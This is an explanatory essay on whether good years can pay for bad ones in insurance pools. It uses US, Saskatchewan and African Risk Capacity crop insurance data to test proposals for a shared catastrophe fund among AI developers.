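# Can good years pay for bad ones? Drought insurance pools and a shared fund for AI developers' catastrophic losses

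## What the comparison between drought pools and an AI fund claims

Farmers pay premiums for crop insurance every year, and it pays them when drought, flood or some other hazard ruins a harvest. In most years the insurer collects more than it pays out, but in a drought year its payouts far exceed its premiums. In 1937 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wanted to insure farmers against lean years by storing part of each bumper crop. Time (1937) called this his "Joseph" plan, after the biblical Joseph, who stored Egypt's grain ahead of a famine. According to Time's *Farmers Crop Insurance*, one committee proposed letting a farmer pay several years' premiums out of a single bumper crop, with taxpayers covering the administrative costs. Congress created the federal crop insurance program in 1938.

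Some writers on AI policy now want a common fund for the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, through which these companies would insure one another against catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also favors a mutual, modeled on the one that US nuclear plant operators formed. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, cites crop insurance as a precedent, but Stetler's industry pool would absorb only "recurring, non-catastrophic losses", with compulsory private insurance below it and federal reinsurance above. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) divides losses in much the same way, with members keeping the ordinary ones and buying cover for anything larger. The strongest form of the drought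 comparison is the claim, bolder than Stetler's, that developers' payments in quiet years could cover the catastrophic years too.

### The basic terms

A pool is a group whose members pay into a common fund that covers any member's losses. The premium is what a member pays for a year's cover. The loss ratio is payouts divided by premiums over some period, so a pool with a ratio of 0.8 has kept 20 cents of every dollar of premiums, and a pool with a ratio of 2.8 has paid out nearly three times what it took in. *Federal Crop Insurance* (Rosch 2021) explains that the US government's version of the ratio excludes the cost of selling and servicing policies and the cost of reinsuring the companies that sell them. At a ratio of 1.0, premiums therefore cover the payouts but leave nothing for these other costs.

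A pool's reserve is the money it has kept from earlier years to pay later losses. (Insurers often use "reserve" more narrowly, for money they set aside for claims they already expect, and call the money they hold against shocks "risk capital".) A pool can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance against its own large losses. The reinsurer charges a fee every year and pays the part of a loss above an agreed level. A backstop is a similar arrangement in which a government promises to pay losses above a set level, sometimes for a fee and sometimes for free.

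### Three flows of money

People use "cross-subsidy" for several different movements of money, and the comparison with drought makes little sense until they come apart.

Within a single year, insurance moves money between members. When hail flattens one farm, its neighbors' premiums pay for the crop. If every farm faces the same chance of hail, this is ordinary insurance. It becomes a cross-subsidy when some members pay more than their expected losses year after year and others pay less. Lewis and Murdock (1999), in *Alternative Means of Redistributing Catastrophic Risk in a National Risk-Management System*, describe a large cross-subsidy outside insurance, in which taxpayers in low-risk states pay for losses in disaster-prone states through federal disaster aid. Crop insurance may have one too, since the American program's soundness depends substantially on Midwestern counties, according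 to farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois agricultural economics publication.

A pool also moves money between years, keeping the surplus from years of low losses and spending it in years of high ones. *Time vs State in Insurance* (2017) points out that most real policies do this on a smaller scale. Textbook insurance only shifts income from good outcomes to bad ones, but most customers pay first and collect later, if at all, so their income also shifts through time. Money can also move from later years to earlier ones. Lewis and Murdock describe disaster risk as "cross-subsidized intertemporally" when a government borrows to pay for a disaster and leaves later taxpayers with the bill. A pool that goes into debt likewise has to collect the money after the loss instead of before it.

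The last flow comes from outside the pool. A government may pay part of each premium (a premium subsidy), cover the running costs, or provide a free backstop. The pool does not have to repay this money, as it would a loan.

### A ten-year ledger

Suppose a drought pool collects 100 in premiums each year. It pays out 80 in each of nine ordinary years and 280 in one drought year. Over the decade, it collects 1,000 and pays out 1,000 (720 in the ordinary years plus 280 in the drought year).

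Do the nine good years subsidize the bad one? Not in the strict sense, and the reason lies in what members buy each spring, when nobody knows whether the rain will come. If drought has a one-in-ten chance every year, the expected payout for any single year is

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 280 = 100,

which is what members pay. The 20 left over after an ordinary harvest is the price of drought cover that members held and turned out not to need. A farmer who quits after nine ordinary years has no more subsidized anyone than a householder whose house never burned down. Rosch states the official aim for US crop policies in similar terms: premiums are "actuarially fair" when their total over many years roughly equals total payouts over the same years.

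The condition about expected losses is important, and an insurer can fail to meet it for a long time without noticing. *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?* (Jaffee and Russell, 2005) cites figures showing that Hurricane Andrew wiped out about ten years of Florida insurers' earnings in 1992, and that the four hurricanes of 2004 wiped out another eleven. The analyst who compiled the figures concluded that insurers had been charging too little for hurricane risk.

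A pool can also balance its books with outside money. If the government pays 60 of each year's 100, the loss ratio for the decade is still 1.0, but members have put in 400 and drawn out 1,000. Such a pool is actuarially fair but far from self-financing, if self-financing means paying all losses over time from members' own contributions, with any outside money repaid.

So far the order of the years has not mattered. It matters a great deal to the fund's balance.

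| End of year | Balance if the drought comes in year ten | Balance if the drought comes in year one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −180 |
| 2 | 40 | −160 |
| 5 | 100 | −100 |
| 9 | 180 | −20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the drought comes last, the pool has 180 in reserve and 100 in new premiums, exactly enough to cover the 280 it owes. If the drought comes first, the pool has only the 100 in premiums and must borrow the other 180. Repaying 20 a year, it needs nine good years to clear an interest-free loan, or a little over twelve at 5 percent interest. Above about 11 percent, the yearly interest on 180 is more than 20, so the pool never gets out of debt, even if no second drought comes.

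If the chance of drought is one in ten each year and the years are independent, a new pool has only about a 39 percent chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of getting through nine ordinary years before its first drought, so the drought will probably come before the reserve is ready. Economists have long known about this problem in catastrophe insurance. According to Reimer's synopsis, *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*, a 1997 paper by Jaffee and Russell, explains that premiums arrive smoothly while losses are highly volatile, so an insurer needs access to a large pool of funds from the day it takes on the risk.

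Reinsurance is one way to get that access. If a reinsurer charged the pool 20 a year and paid every loss above 80, the pool would break even every year, and the reinsurer would be the one waiting for premiums to cover the payout. *Reinsurance Terminology*, a glossary from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, defines the payback period as the number of years of premium that add up to one payout. Here, a payout of 200 divided by a premium of 20 gives ten years. A real reinsurer would want more than 20 a year, since it has its own expenses and shareholders.

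### What developers might share

A drought is one cause that damages many farms at once. For AI developers, "shared" is a looser term that can describe three quite different events.

One developer's failure can harm many people. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one company's model could affect many businesses at once. An insurer covering those businesses would face many claims together, as it would in a drought, while a pool of developers would face a claim from only one member, however large. The agricultural equivalent would be a dam that bursts on one farm and floods the whole valley.

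Or one cause can hit several developers in the same period. Attackers might find a way around safeguards that works on every company's models, or a flaw might turn up in software that all of them run. Several members then have claims at the same time, and fewer are left to pay. This is the case that resembles drought. Insurers call such losses correlated, meaning that they tend to strike many members together because they share a cause.

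In the remaining case, one developer has an accident and others pay part of the losses. Trout and colleagues discuss a liability regime for catastrophes that would bankrupt the responsible company. The rest of the industry would pay what that company could not, even if the other developers were not at fault. A pool can reach a similar result by agreement through retrospective assessment, in which members commit beforehand to a payment they owe only after a loss.

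A shared safety incident is an AI failure whose cause or cost affects more than one developer. A disaster at one company does not qualify, even if it has a million victims, unless other developers suffer the same failure or end up paying for it.

### The argument

Written out, the argument by analogy has five premises.

1. In ordinary years, developers pay more into the fund than it pays out, and the surplus stays there.
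2. A bad year is bounded: its cost is a manageable multiple of one year's premiums.
3. The odds of a bad year are stable, and the years are roughly independent of one another.
4. Members keep paying, after a catastrophe as well as before it.
5. If a large loss comes early, someone covers the shortfall until the members have repaid it.

The conclusion is that the fund finances itself.

The ledger assumed the second half of the first premise, but in practice a large idle surplus is hard to keep. Reimer lists Jaffee and Russell's reasons American insurers seldom built one up for catastrophes: accounting rules did not let them dedicate it irrevocably to future losses, the tax authorities treated it as income, and holding a lot of cash made a company an attractive takeover target.

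In crop insurance, the contract limits how much a bad year can cost. Rosch gives the example of a farmer who averages 100 bushels an acre and buys 75 percent coverage. A harvest of 65 bushels brings a payment for 10 bushels, and a total failure brings the maximum payment, for 75. Adding up the maximum payments on all policies gives the pool's largest possible loss before anyone has planted. A developers' fund would presumably pay mostly for harm to other people, so its policies would have to set an explicit limit. If the bad year in the ledger cost 2,800 instead of 280, nine years of surplus would contribute only 180 toward a gap of 2,700.

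Stable odds let a pool set next year's premium from past losses. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, a proposal for AI risk pools modeled on shipowners' mutual clubs, counts a long record of losses among the conditions that insurance needs. If the chance of drought rose from one in ten to one in five and nobody noticed, expected payouts would rise to 120 a year against premiums of 100, and the pool would lose an average of 20 a year while appearing to build a reserve. Independence between years keeps the chance that any two given years in a row are both droughts at one in a hundred when the odds of drought are one in ten.

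The fourth premise matters most when the drought comes first. If half the members left after year one, the annual surplus would drop from 20 to 10, and repaying the 180 would take eighteen good years instead of nine. The farmers who stayed would also be repaying money that had gone to the farmers who left. The transfer between years would have become a cross-subsidy between members, and each remaining member would have a reason to leave too.

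A fund could cover an early loss by borrowing, without relying on charity. Jaffee and Russell suggest that the government lend to insurers at market rates after a catastrophe, until they can raise private capital, much as a central bank lends to banks in temporary difficulty. A fund that repaid such a loan would still count as self-financing, unlike one that received a grant. But the lender has to stay willing for as long as the debt lasts. Congress declined to fund the continuation of the federal crop program within a few years of its start. In a statement held by the American Presidency Project, President Roosevelt noted that the reason Congress gave was that crop insurance was too expensive.

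## How US crop insurance pays for drought years

Congress later revived the program and, in 1980, changed it so that the government pays part of each farmer's premium and private companies sell the policies. By 2019, according to Rosch, farmers were insuring more than 90 percent of the country's planted corn, soybean and cotton acres through the program.

The program's accounts resemble those of the drought pool in the ten-year ledger, with surpluses in most years and very large deficits in a few. Whether the surpluses pay for the deficits depends on whether the federal subsidy counts as premium along with what farmers pay.

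### From the farmer to the Treasury

The average premium for an acre of corn in 2025 was $69, of which the farmer paid $25 and the federal government $44 (Schnitkey, Monaco and colleagues, *Crop Insurance Loss Experience in 2025*, 2026). The Risk Management Agency, part of the Department of Agriculture, sets or approves the premium, and every company has to charge it. Joseph Glauber, an economist who chaired the program's board from 2008 to 2014, explains in *Crop Insurance and Private Sector Delivery* (2016) that the premium covers only expected crop losses. The government separately pays crop insurers for office costs and agents' commissions, which a home insurer would add to the premium.

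The government's share of the premium varies with the policy. In the schedule Rosch gives for 2021, farmers paid only a fee of $655 per crop per county for a basic policy against catastrophic losses. The government paid 59 percent of the premium for a policy guaranteeing 70 percent of the normal harvest, and 38 percent for one guaranteeing 85 percent. Those shares rose to 80 and 53 percent for farmers who insured all their land under one crop in a county as a single unit.

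The farmer signs up before planting but usually pays the premium several months later. The insurance company must then pass the money to the government within 30 days, so it earns almost no interest on the premium, and if the farmer never pays, the company bears the loss. When a crop fails, the money for the claim comes from an escrow account that the government funds, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation/Risk Management Agency's Financial Statements for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The company's share of the year's gain or loss is settled later with the government.

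The government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation backs the program. Congress funds it through a permanent appropriation of "such sums as necessary", which has no fixed limit, and Rosch notes that the corporation can also borrow from the Treasury. Farmers with valid claims therefore don't have to wait for Congress to pass a relief bill or worry about whether earlier premiums left enough money to pay them.

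### How companies and the government split the result

The companies share in gains and losses under the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (2026), which runs for one year at a time. A company selling in a state must accept every eligible farmer there, but it can choose how much of the risk to keep. It sorts its policies in each state into two funds. In the Assigned Risk Fund, where companies tend to put the policies they expect to do worst, it keeps 20 percent of premiums and losses and passes the rest to the Corporation. In the Commercial Fund, it can keep anywhere from 35 to 100 percent.

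The two sides then divide the gain or loss on whatever the company kept. These are the company's shares in the Commercial Fund, where each percentage applies only to the slice of the result that falls within its band:

| Loss ratio | Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5% of the gain | 5% of the gain |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 40% of the gain | 40% of the gain |
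| 0.65 to 1.00 | 75% of the gain | 97.5% of the gain |
| 1.00 to 1.60 | 65% of the loss | 42.5% of the loss |
| 1.60 to 2.20 | 45% of the loss | 20% of the loss |
| 2.20 to 5.00 | 10% of the loss | 5% of the loss |
| Above 5.00 | None | None |

Suppose a company keeps $100 million of premiums in Iowa and a drought pushes payouts to $200 million, a loss of $100 million. The company bears 65 percent of the first $60 million and 45 percent of the next $40 million, for a total of $57 million, and the government covers the other $43 million. In Kansas, the same drought would cost the company $33.5 million. If the company had put those policies in the Assigned Risk Fund, it would have kept only $20 million of the premiums and borne an even smaller share of the losses on them, about $1.4 million in total.

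The scale also limits how much a company can lose. On $100 million of retained Commercial Fund premiums, the most it can lose is $94 million in Iowa or $51.5 million in Kansas. These figures leave out a final adjustment in which, Rosch reports, companies as of 2021 passed 6.5 percent of their overall net gain or loss to the government. The government's own losses are limited only by the total cover sold, which was $159 billion for the 2025 crop, or about nine and a half times the premiums.

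### The 0.88 target

By law, the Department of Agriculture must aim for a projected loss ratio of no more than 1.0. Schnitkey and colleagues report that its Risk Management Agency often sets premiums to produce a ratio of 0.88, which leaves 12 cents of each premium dollar for what they call a loss reserve.

The 0.88 is an average over good and bad harvests, so it already includes the expected cost of droughts. The other 12 cents is a margin in case the estimate proves too low or a year is exceptionally bad. This margin isn't money that a pool has kept in reserve, and it may or may not actually be saved.

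### Thirty-seven years of premiums and payouts

The table below covers every crop year from 1989 to 2025. Amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. "Total premium" includes the government's share. The last column shows payouts divided by what farmers themselves paid.

| Year | Total premium | Paid by farmers | Payouts | Loss ratio | Payouts per farmer dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
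| 1989 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 1.49 | 1.99 |
| 1990 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| 1991 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| 1992 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 1.63 |
| 1993 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.66 | 2.19 | 2.98 |
| 1994 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 1995 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 1.57 | 1.02 | 2.40 |
| 1996 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 1.49 | 0.81 | 1.74 |
| 1997 | 1.78 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 1998 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 1.68 | 0.89 | 1.80 |
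| 1999 | 2.31 | 1.36 | 2.43 | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| 2000 | 2.54 | 1.59 | 2.59 | 1.02 | 1.63 |
| 2001 | 2.96 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.00 | 2.49 |
| 2002 | 2.92 | 1.17 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 3.46 |
| 2003 | 3.43 | 1.39 | 3.26 | 0.95 | 2.35 |
| 2004 | 4.19 | 1.71 | 3.21 | 0.77 | 1.88 |
| 2005 | 3.95 | 1.61 | 2.37 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| 2006 | 4.58 | 1.90 | 3.50 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| 2007 | 6.56 | 2.74 | 3.55 | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| 2008 | 9.85 | 4.16 | 8.68 | 0.88 | 2.09 |
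| 2009 | 8.95 | 3.52 | 5.22 | 0.58 | 1.48 |
| 2010 | 7.60 | 2.88 | 4.25 | 0.56 | 1.48 |
| 2011 | 11.97 | 4.51 | 10.87 | 0.91 | 2.41 |
| 2012 | 11.12 | 4.14 | 17.45 | 1.57 | 4.22 |
| 2013 | 11.81 | 4.51 | 12.08 | 1.02 | 2.68 |
| 2014 | 10.07 | 3.86 | 9.14 | 0.91 | 2.37 |
| 2015 | 9.77 | 3.68 | 6.32 | 0.65 | 1.72 |
| 2016 | 9.33 | 3.46 | 3.91 | 0.42 | 1.13 |
| 2017 | 10.09 | 3.73 | 5.45 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
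| 2018 | 9.91 | 3.64 | 7.34 | 0.74 | 2.02 |
| 2019 | 10.23 | 3.82 | 10.69 | 1.04 | 2.80 |
| 2020 | 10.21 | 3.86 | 9.17 | 0.90 | 2.37 |
| 2021 | 14.29 | 5.44 | 9.76 | 0.68 | 1.79 |
| 2022 | 19.24 | 7.26 | 20.00 | 1.04 | 2.76 |
| 2023 | 18.11 | 6.78 | 17.79 | 0.98 | 2.62 |
| 2024 | 15.88 | 6.00 | 15.10 | 0.95 | 2.52 |
| 2025 | 16.83 | 6.24 | 11.48 | 0.68 | 1.84 |
| All years | 260.58 | 103.05 | 224.69 | 0.86 | 2.18 |

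The figures for the first four years come from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Summary of Business Report for 1989 thru 1992* (2026). Figures for later years come from its reports for 1993 thru 2002 (2016), 1994 thru 2003 (2026), 2003 thru 2012 (2026), 2013 thru 2022 (2026), 2023 thru 2026 (2026) and 2024 thru 2027 (2026), and those for the 2025 crop come from its *Nationwide Summary* (2026). All figures exclude livestock policies.

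Payouts exceeded total premiums in 13 of the 37 years. Nine of those came before 2003, when the program was much smaller. Schnitkey and colleagues give a mean loss ratio of 0.93 for 1989 to 2025 and 0.80 for 2016 to 2025, and the table reproduces both. These figures average the yearly ratios, so 1993, with $0.76 billion of premiums, counts as much as 2022, with $19.24 billion. Dividing total payouts by total premiums gives 0.86 for the whole period and 0.83 for the last ten years. By that measure the program has been slightly below its 0.88 target. For 2025 Schnitkey and colleagues give 0.67, from data as of mid-July 2026. By September late claims had raised the official figure to 0.68.

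### The 2012 drought

Schnitkey and colleagues call the 2012 drought one of the worst in a century. Payouts came to $17.45 billion against $11.12 billion in total premiums, a gap of $6.33 billion. Glauber reports how the companies and taxpayers divided the gap, which makes it possible to trace the whole payout to its sources:

| Source of the money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Farmers' premiums | 4.1 |
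| Government's share of premiums | 7.0 |
| Companies' underwriting losses | 1.3 |
| Government's underwriting losses | 5.0 |

Farmers' premiums for the year covered about 24 cents of each dollar paid out, insurance companies covered about 8 cents, and taxpayers covered the rest. The cost of delivering the insurance was additional.

The companies' sorting of policies also failed in 2012. In most years the Commercial Fund, where they keep the policies they like best, has a much lower loss ratio than the Assigned Risk Fund. In 2012 its ratio was 1.64, compared with 1.28 for the Assigned Risk Fund. The same reversal happened in 1993, another year of widespread losses in the Corn Belt. Companies held a lot of Corn Belt business in the Commercial Fund because it was usually profitable, so a single regional disaster caused losses on many of their best policies at once.

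Even so, a national loss ratio of 1.57 is well below the imaginary drought pool's 2.8. The federal program covers many crops in every state, and a drought in Iowa doesn't damage almonds in California.

### Where the surpluses went

In 2009 total premiums exceeded payouts by $3.7 billion. According to Glauber, the companies took $2.3 billion of this and the government took $1.4 billion. The companies' share of the 2009 gain was therefore about 62 percent, compared with about 21 percent of the 2012 loss. This is roughly consistent with the sliding scale, which gives companies most of an ordinary gain and shields them from most of an extreme loss.

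Over many years, this asymmetry costs the government money. From 1992 to 2015, total premiums exceeded payouts by $13.2 billion, for a loss ratio of 0.89, about what the 12 percent reserve was supposed to produce. Over the same period, the companies had net underwriting gains of $15.4 billion, according to Glauber's figures. The government must therefore have kept none of the surplus and lost about $2.2 billion, before counting premium subsidies or delivery costs.

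These gains are arguably the price of private capital, which any insurer would charge for bearing risk, and the companies did lose $1.3 billion in 2012. But because the gains pay for that capital, a loss ratio below 1.0 is a poor guide to how much money is available for the next drought.

The government also pays the companies to sell and service policies. The Office of Inspector General puts this reimbursement at $2.3 billion for 2025. The rate depends on the policy. For example, it is 18.5 percent of premium for one common type of revenue cover and 6 percent for catastrophic cover. Across crops and livestock, the total was about an eighth of all premiums. Even if the 12 percent margin had been saved, these delivery costs alone would use it up.

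Critics think delivery costs too much. Glauber found that agents' commissions made up almost 60 percent of reported delivery expenses from 1992 to 2012, against about 30 percent in other property and casualty insurance. Companies can't compete on price, so they offer agents more money to bring them farmers. American Growers, then the largest crop insurer, expanded this way and collapsed in 2002, when drought in Nebraska turned its underwriting gains into losses. The companies reply that the reimbursements don't cover their full expenses. Glauber suggests letting them compete on price to see what delivery really costs.

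### The same years on farmers' money

Corn losses were very low in 2025, with a loss ratio of 0.40. Total premiums were $69 an acre and payouts averaged $28, leaving a surplus of $41. But farmers paid only $25 of the premium and the subsidy covered the rest, so as a group they still came out $3 an acre ahead.

*Cashing In on Federal Crop Insurance* (2026), by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, finds that across the whole program, payouts exceeded farmers' premiums in every year from 2016 to 2025, and farmers received $2.14 for each dollar they paid. Official data confirm the pattern, but the group's figures include livestock policies only from 2023 onward. For crops alone, farmers received $2.20 per dollar over the ten years, and the total excess is still about $60 billion. The gap was smallest in 2016, when farmers paid $3.46 billion and received $3.91 billion.

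In the 37 crop years starting with 1989, farmers paid more in premiums than they received in payouts only once, in 1994, when they paid $695 million and received $601 million. Rosch, who counts by fiscal year instead of crop year, also finds that farmers paid more than they received in 2010, so the timing of payments makes some difference. Over all 37 crop years, payouts exceeded farmers' premiums by $121.6 billion.

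None of this means that losses were unusually high. It follows from the size of the subsidy. Payouts per farmer dollar equal the loss ratio divided by the farmers' share of the premium:

payouts ÷ farmers' premiums = loss ratio ÷ farmers' share.

In 2025 farmers paid 37 percent of total premiums. At the target loss ratio of 0.88, they should expect about $2.38 in payouts for each dollar they pay (0.88 ÷ 0.37). Their own premiums would produce a surplus only if the program's loss ratio fell below 0.37, and the lowest in the table is 0.42. In 1994 farmers still paid 73 percent of premiums, so a loss ratio of 0.63 was low enough for a surplus.

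Between 2016 and 2025, farmers' payments alone never produced a surplus that could be saved for bad years. The government put in money every year, though the amount varied.

### Why the government pays

The argument for the subsidy starts from the fact that Congress passes a relief bill when drought ruins uninsured farmers. In the 1970s these disaster payments were large, and few farmers bought federal crop insurance. According to GAO's *Crop Insurance* (1993), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, the 1980 reform was meant to enroll so many farmers that other disaster relief could end. It hadn't done so by 1993, when the program covered only 84 million acres.

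Congress then raised the government's share of premiums from 27 percent in 1994 to 58 percent in 1995, and insured land more than doubled, from 100 million acres to 221 million. This was partly because a rule temporarily required farmers to have cover in order to receive other farm payments, and acreage fell to 182 million by 1997. A second large increase raised the government's share from 37 percent in 2000 to 60 percent in 2001. Acreage grew by only about 2 percent that time, but total premiums grew by 17 percent, which fits Glauber's view that higher subsidies encouraged farmers to buy higher levels of cover.

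So the subsidy probably does bring in farmers who would otherwise stay out, although later increases seem to have bought more cover per farm than new farms. Glauber notes that many economists expect demand to be negligible without it. (Private crop insurance had already failed before 1938, in part because losses struck so many farmers at once.)

The evidence on disaster relief is weaker. Rosch's figures show that permanent and supplemental disaster programs still cost an average of $1.8 billion a year from 2014 to 2018, alongside $6.2 billion for crop insurance. The disaster programs averaged $2.0 billion a year in 2019 and 2020, when farmers also received $23.8 billion a year because of trade disputes and the pandemic, which crop insurance was never meant to cover. Relief might well have been higher if fewer farmers had been insured, but the original hope that insurance would replace it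 has not been met.

Critics mainly object that the program is an income subsidy with an insurance policy attached, because it nearly always pays farmers more than they put in. Taxpayers for Common Sense calls it "more like a federal income entitlement than actual insurance" for some crops and regions, since net gains vary widely across the country. I think the critics are right that the program subsidizes farmers' incomes, but they underrate the protection it provides. A corn grower whose crop fails in a drought gets a large payment when it's needed, whoever paid for the policy. But a smaller subsidy might provide much of the same protection, and the current one is hard to justify solely as a way to encourage participation when most major cropland is already in the program.

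Congress instead raised premium subsidy rates in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025. The increases were especially large for what Schnitkey and colleagues call area supplemental programs, which add to a farmer's main policy and pay according to results for the whole county. For the 2025 crop, the government paid about 65 percent of the premium on the main add-on policies for corn.

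Early figures suggest that the federal share of premiums will be larger in 2026. By March 9, 2026, the government was paying 59.7 percent of the premiums recorded so far for that year's crops, compared with 57.4 percent at the same stage a year earlier. Acreage under add-on policies had nearly doubled, from 22 million to 42 million acres. These figures are partial because they predate most spring planting, and add-on acreage had already grown quickly between the 2024 and 2025 crops. If farmers keep buying the same policies, higher subsidy rates reduce the share of premiums that farmers pay without changing the program's official loss ratio.

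### In what sense the program finances itself

Counting all premiums, regardless of who paid them, the program took in $260.6 billion over 37 years and paid out $224.7 billion. Officials call it actuarially sound in this sense. That is an achievement, because it means the government has priced drought and other hazards reasonably well on average.

But the program depends on government money. Farmers paid in $103.1 billion, less than half of what they received, and the government doesn't ask for the rest back. To cover the full 2025 premium and the cost of delivering the insurance, farmers would have had to pay roughly three times as much as they did that year.

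The Treasury covers drought years through the federal budget, not from a fund built up in good years. It pays out more in a drought year than in a good one. A fiscal 2026 spending schedule on the website OpenOMB, *Administrative and Operating Expenses and 1 other account*, lists about $0.6 billion brought forward from the year before and a new appropriation of $19.4 billion. A later version allots $21.5 billion to payouts, delivery expenses and companies' underwriting gains. At that rate, the balance brought forward would last about ten days.

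A locked fund that opened in 1989 could have paid for the 2012 drought instead. If it had received every premium, including the government's share, and paid every claim, it would have held $14.7 billion by the end of 2011, enough to cover the drought with $8.3 billion left over. This assumes that the fund neither earned nor owed interest, that companies took no profits, and that someone else paid for delivery. On the same assumptions, a fund that opened in 2003 would never have gone into debt.

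But the 1989 fund would have started with five years of losses. By the end of 1993 it would have owed $1.8 billion, more than twice that year's premiums, and it would have stayed in debt until 2005. Much of the recovery would have come from growth, since annual premiums had risen fivefold and the later surpluses were far larger than the early losses. The federal program got through those sixteen years because the Treasury backed it.

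## Drought pools that hold their own reserves

The US Treasury pays for American droughts out of each year's budget, whereas Saskatchewan's crop insurer builds up a reserve in good years and spends it in a drought. African Risk Capacity, which insures African governments, started with a loan that it has to repay from later surpluses. Some Indian crop insurers return part of their surplus to the state government after a good harvest, and in exchange the state pays the largest losses after a bad one.

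### Saskatchewan before and after 2021

Legislation in Saskatchewan, a Canadian prairie province, provides for a crop insurance fund and reinsurance to protect it. By 2020 the province's insurer had accumulated a surplus of C$2.4 billion, plus a sizable surplus in a reinsurance fund, according to *Surplus in Saskatchewan crop insurance account needs to be recognized*, a statement from the province's agricultural producers' association (APAS).

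In 2021 drought struck the whole province. 620 CKRM's *Sask farm leaders welcome Sask Crop Insurance improvements in 2022* reported that the insurer paid out $2.4 billion, including a record $50 million for forage crops. The reserve was therefore about as large as the total payout, before counting premiums for 2021 or any help from the reinsurance fund. Saskatchewan was like the luckier pool in the ledger, whose drought comes in year ten.

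Even so, the provincial government blamed crop insurance payments for its budget deficit that year. APAS thought it unfair to blame farmers "in a drought year when that surplus gets used up". The two sides may have been looking at different periods. If a government includes its crop insurer's results in its own accounts, the insurer's surpluses improve the budget in good years, and spending them produces a deficit in the drought year. The province had to explain the deficit to voters even though the money for the payments had already been set aside.

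Rebuilding started slowly because the insurer bases premium rates on past harvests, with a one-year lag. The 2022 rates reflected the strong harvest of 2020 but not the failed one of 2021, which would first affect rates in 2023. As a result, the average premium rate fell the year after the drought, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Government of Canada and Saskatchewan remain committed to supporting producers* (2022).

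Farmers paid more per acre in 2022, but only because they bought more cover. The average premium rose 40 percent, from $8.59 to $12.05 an acre. Average cover rose 48 percent, to a record $405 an acre, mostly because crop prices had gone up. Each dollar of cover therefore cost about 5 percent less than before the drought. The increase in cover also raised the fund's potential losses by nearly half. A drought as severe as that of 2021, on the same acreage, would have cost about $3.6 billion in 2022, and the fund had just spent most or all of its savings.

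The lag has some merit because farmers who have just lost a crop are in a bad position to pay a surcharge, and a sharp increase might drive some of them out of the pool. There is no sign that many left. Farmers insured more than 85 percent of the province's seeded acres in 2025, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Governments of Canada and Saskatchewan announce continued support* (2026).

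By 2025 the fund was probably running a large surplus again. The insurer's chief executive, Jeff Morrow, gave mid-year figures of about $1.2 billion in premiums and $675 million in claims, according to 620 CKRM. Those figures were not final, and later claims could have reduced the $525 million difference. At $525 million a year, the fund would need between four and five years to save another $2.4 billion. In February 2026 the federal and provincial governments were still saying that better harvests had "helped renew strength" in the program, which suggests that recovery from the 2021 drought took at least four years.

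Governments helped farmers save the $2.4 billion. Farmers normally pay about 40 percent of the premium, and the federal and provincial governments pay the rest. On the mid-year figures for 2025, the farmers' share would have been about $480 million, nearly $200 million less than the claims. As in the United States, farmers' payments alone would not cover claims even in a good year. The Saskatchewan government alone has budgeted $524.3 million for crop insurance premiums and compensation for wildlife damage in 2026–27, according to its *Ministry of Agriculture 2026-27 Business Plan*.

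Saskatchewan's program, unlike the American one, has a fund that keeps the surplus. Governments put money in before the drought, and it was still there when the crops failed.

### African Risk Capacity's borrowed capital

A new pool has no savings, so African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union initiative, borrowed money before it sold any insurance. Its insurance company, ARC Ltd., is a mutual based in Bermuda that opened in 2014. It sells governments drought cover and newer policies against cyclones, floods and epidemics.

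According to ARC Ltd.'s *Integrated Annual Report 2023* (2024), the company's starting capital came from interest-free loans that it must repay by March 2034. The German state development bank KfW lent $48.4 million in March 2014, and the British government lent £30 million, then worth $49.9 million.

An interest-free loan is partly a gift, because ARC can invest the money and keep the earnings. The company's accounts value this gift at $31.9 million, nearly a third of the total, using an interest rate of only 2 percent. At 5 percent, it would have been worth about $61 million.

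The lenders can also take their money back early. If ARC becomes "Financially Unsustainable", each may withdraw whatever remains of its capital, and ARC must stop issuing policies. A lender can also withdraw if it reasonably objects to a particular country's membership. ARC has to meet its obligations to existing policyholders first, so a country with a valid claim has some protection. But the pool could close before a country can buy insurance for the following season.

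To join the mutual, a country needs a certificate of good standing from ARC's parent agency, and it remains a member only while it holds a current policy. By the end of 2023, 39 countries had signed up with ARC, but only 15 had bought insurance that year. Three of them, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, had dropped out earlier and come back. Aid agencies can buy policies that match a government's, so they too receive money when a drought triggers a payout.

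It is an unusual mutual, since the countries it insures have no right to its surplus. Under its rules, only the lenders do.

### How long the loan has lasted

ARC's results since 2021 show how quickly drought can use up starting capital. Amounts are in millions of US dollars.

| Year | Profit or loss | Accumulated loss at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −5.3 | 11.5 |
| 2022 | −26.8 | 38.3 |
| 2023 | +14.2 | 24.1 |
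| 2024 | −38 | about 62 |
| 2025 | +13.5 | about 49 |

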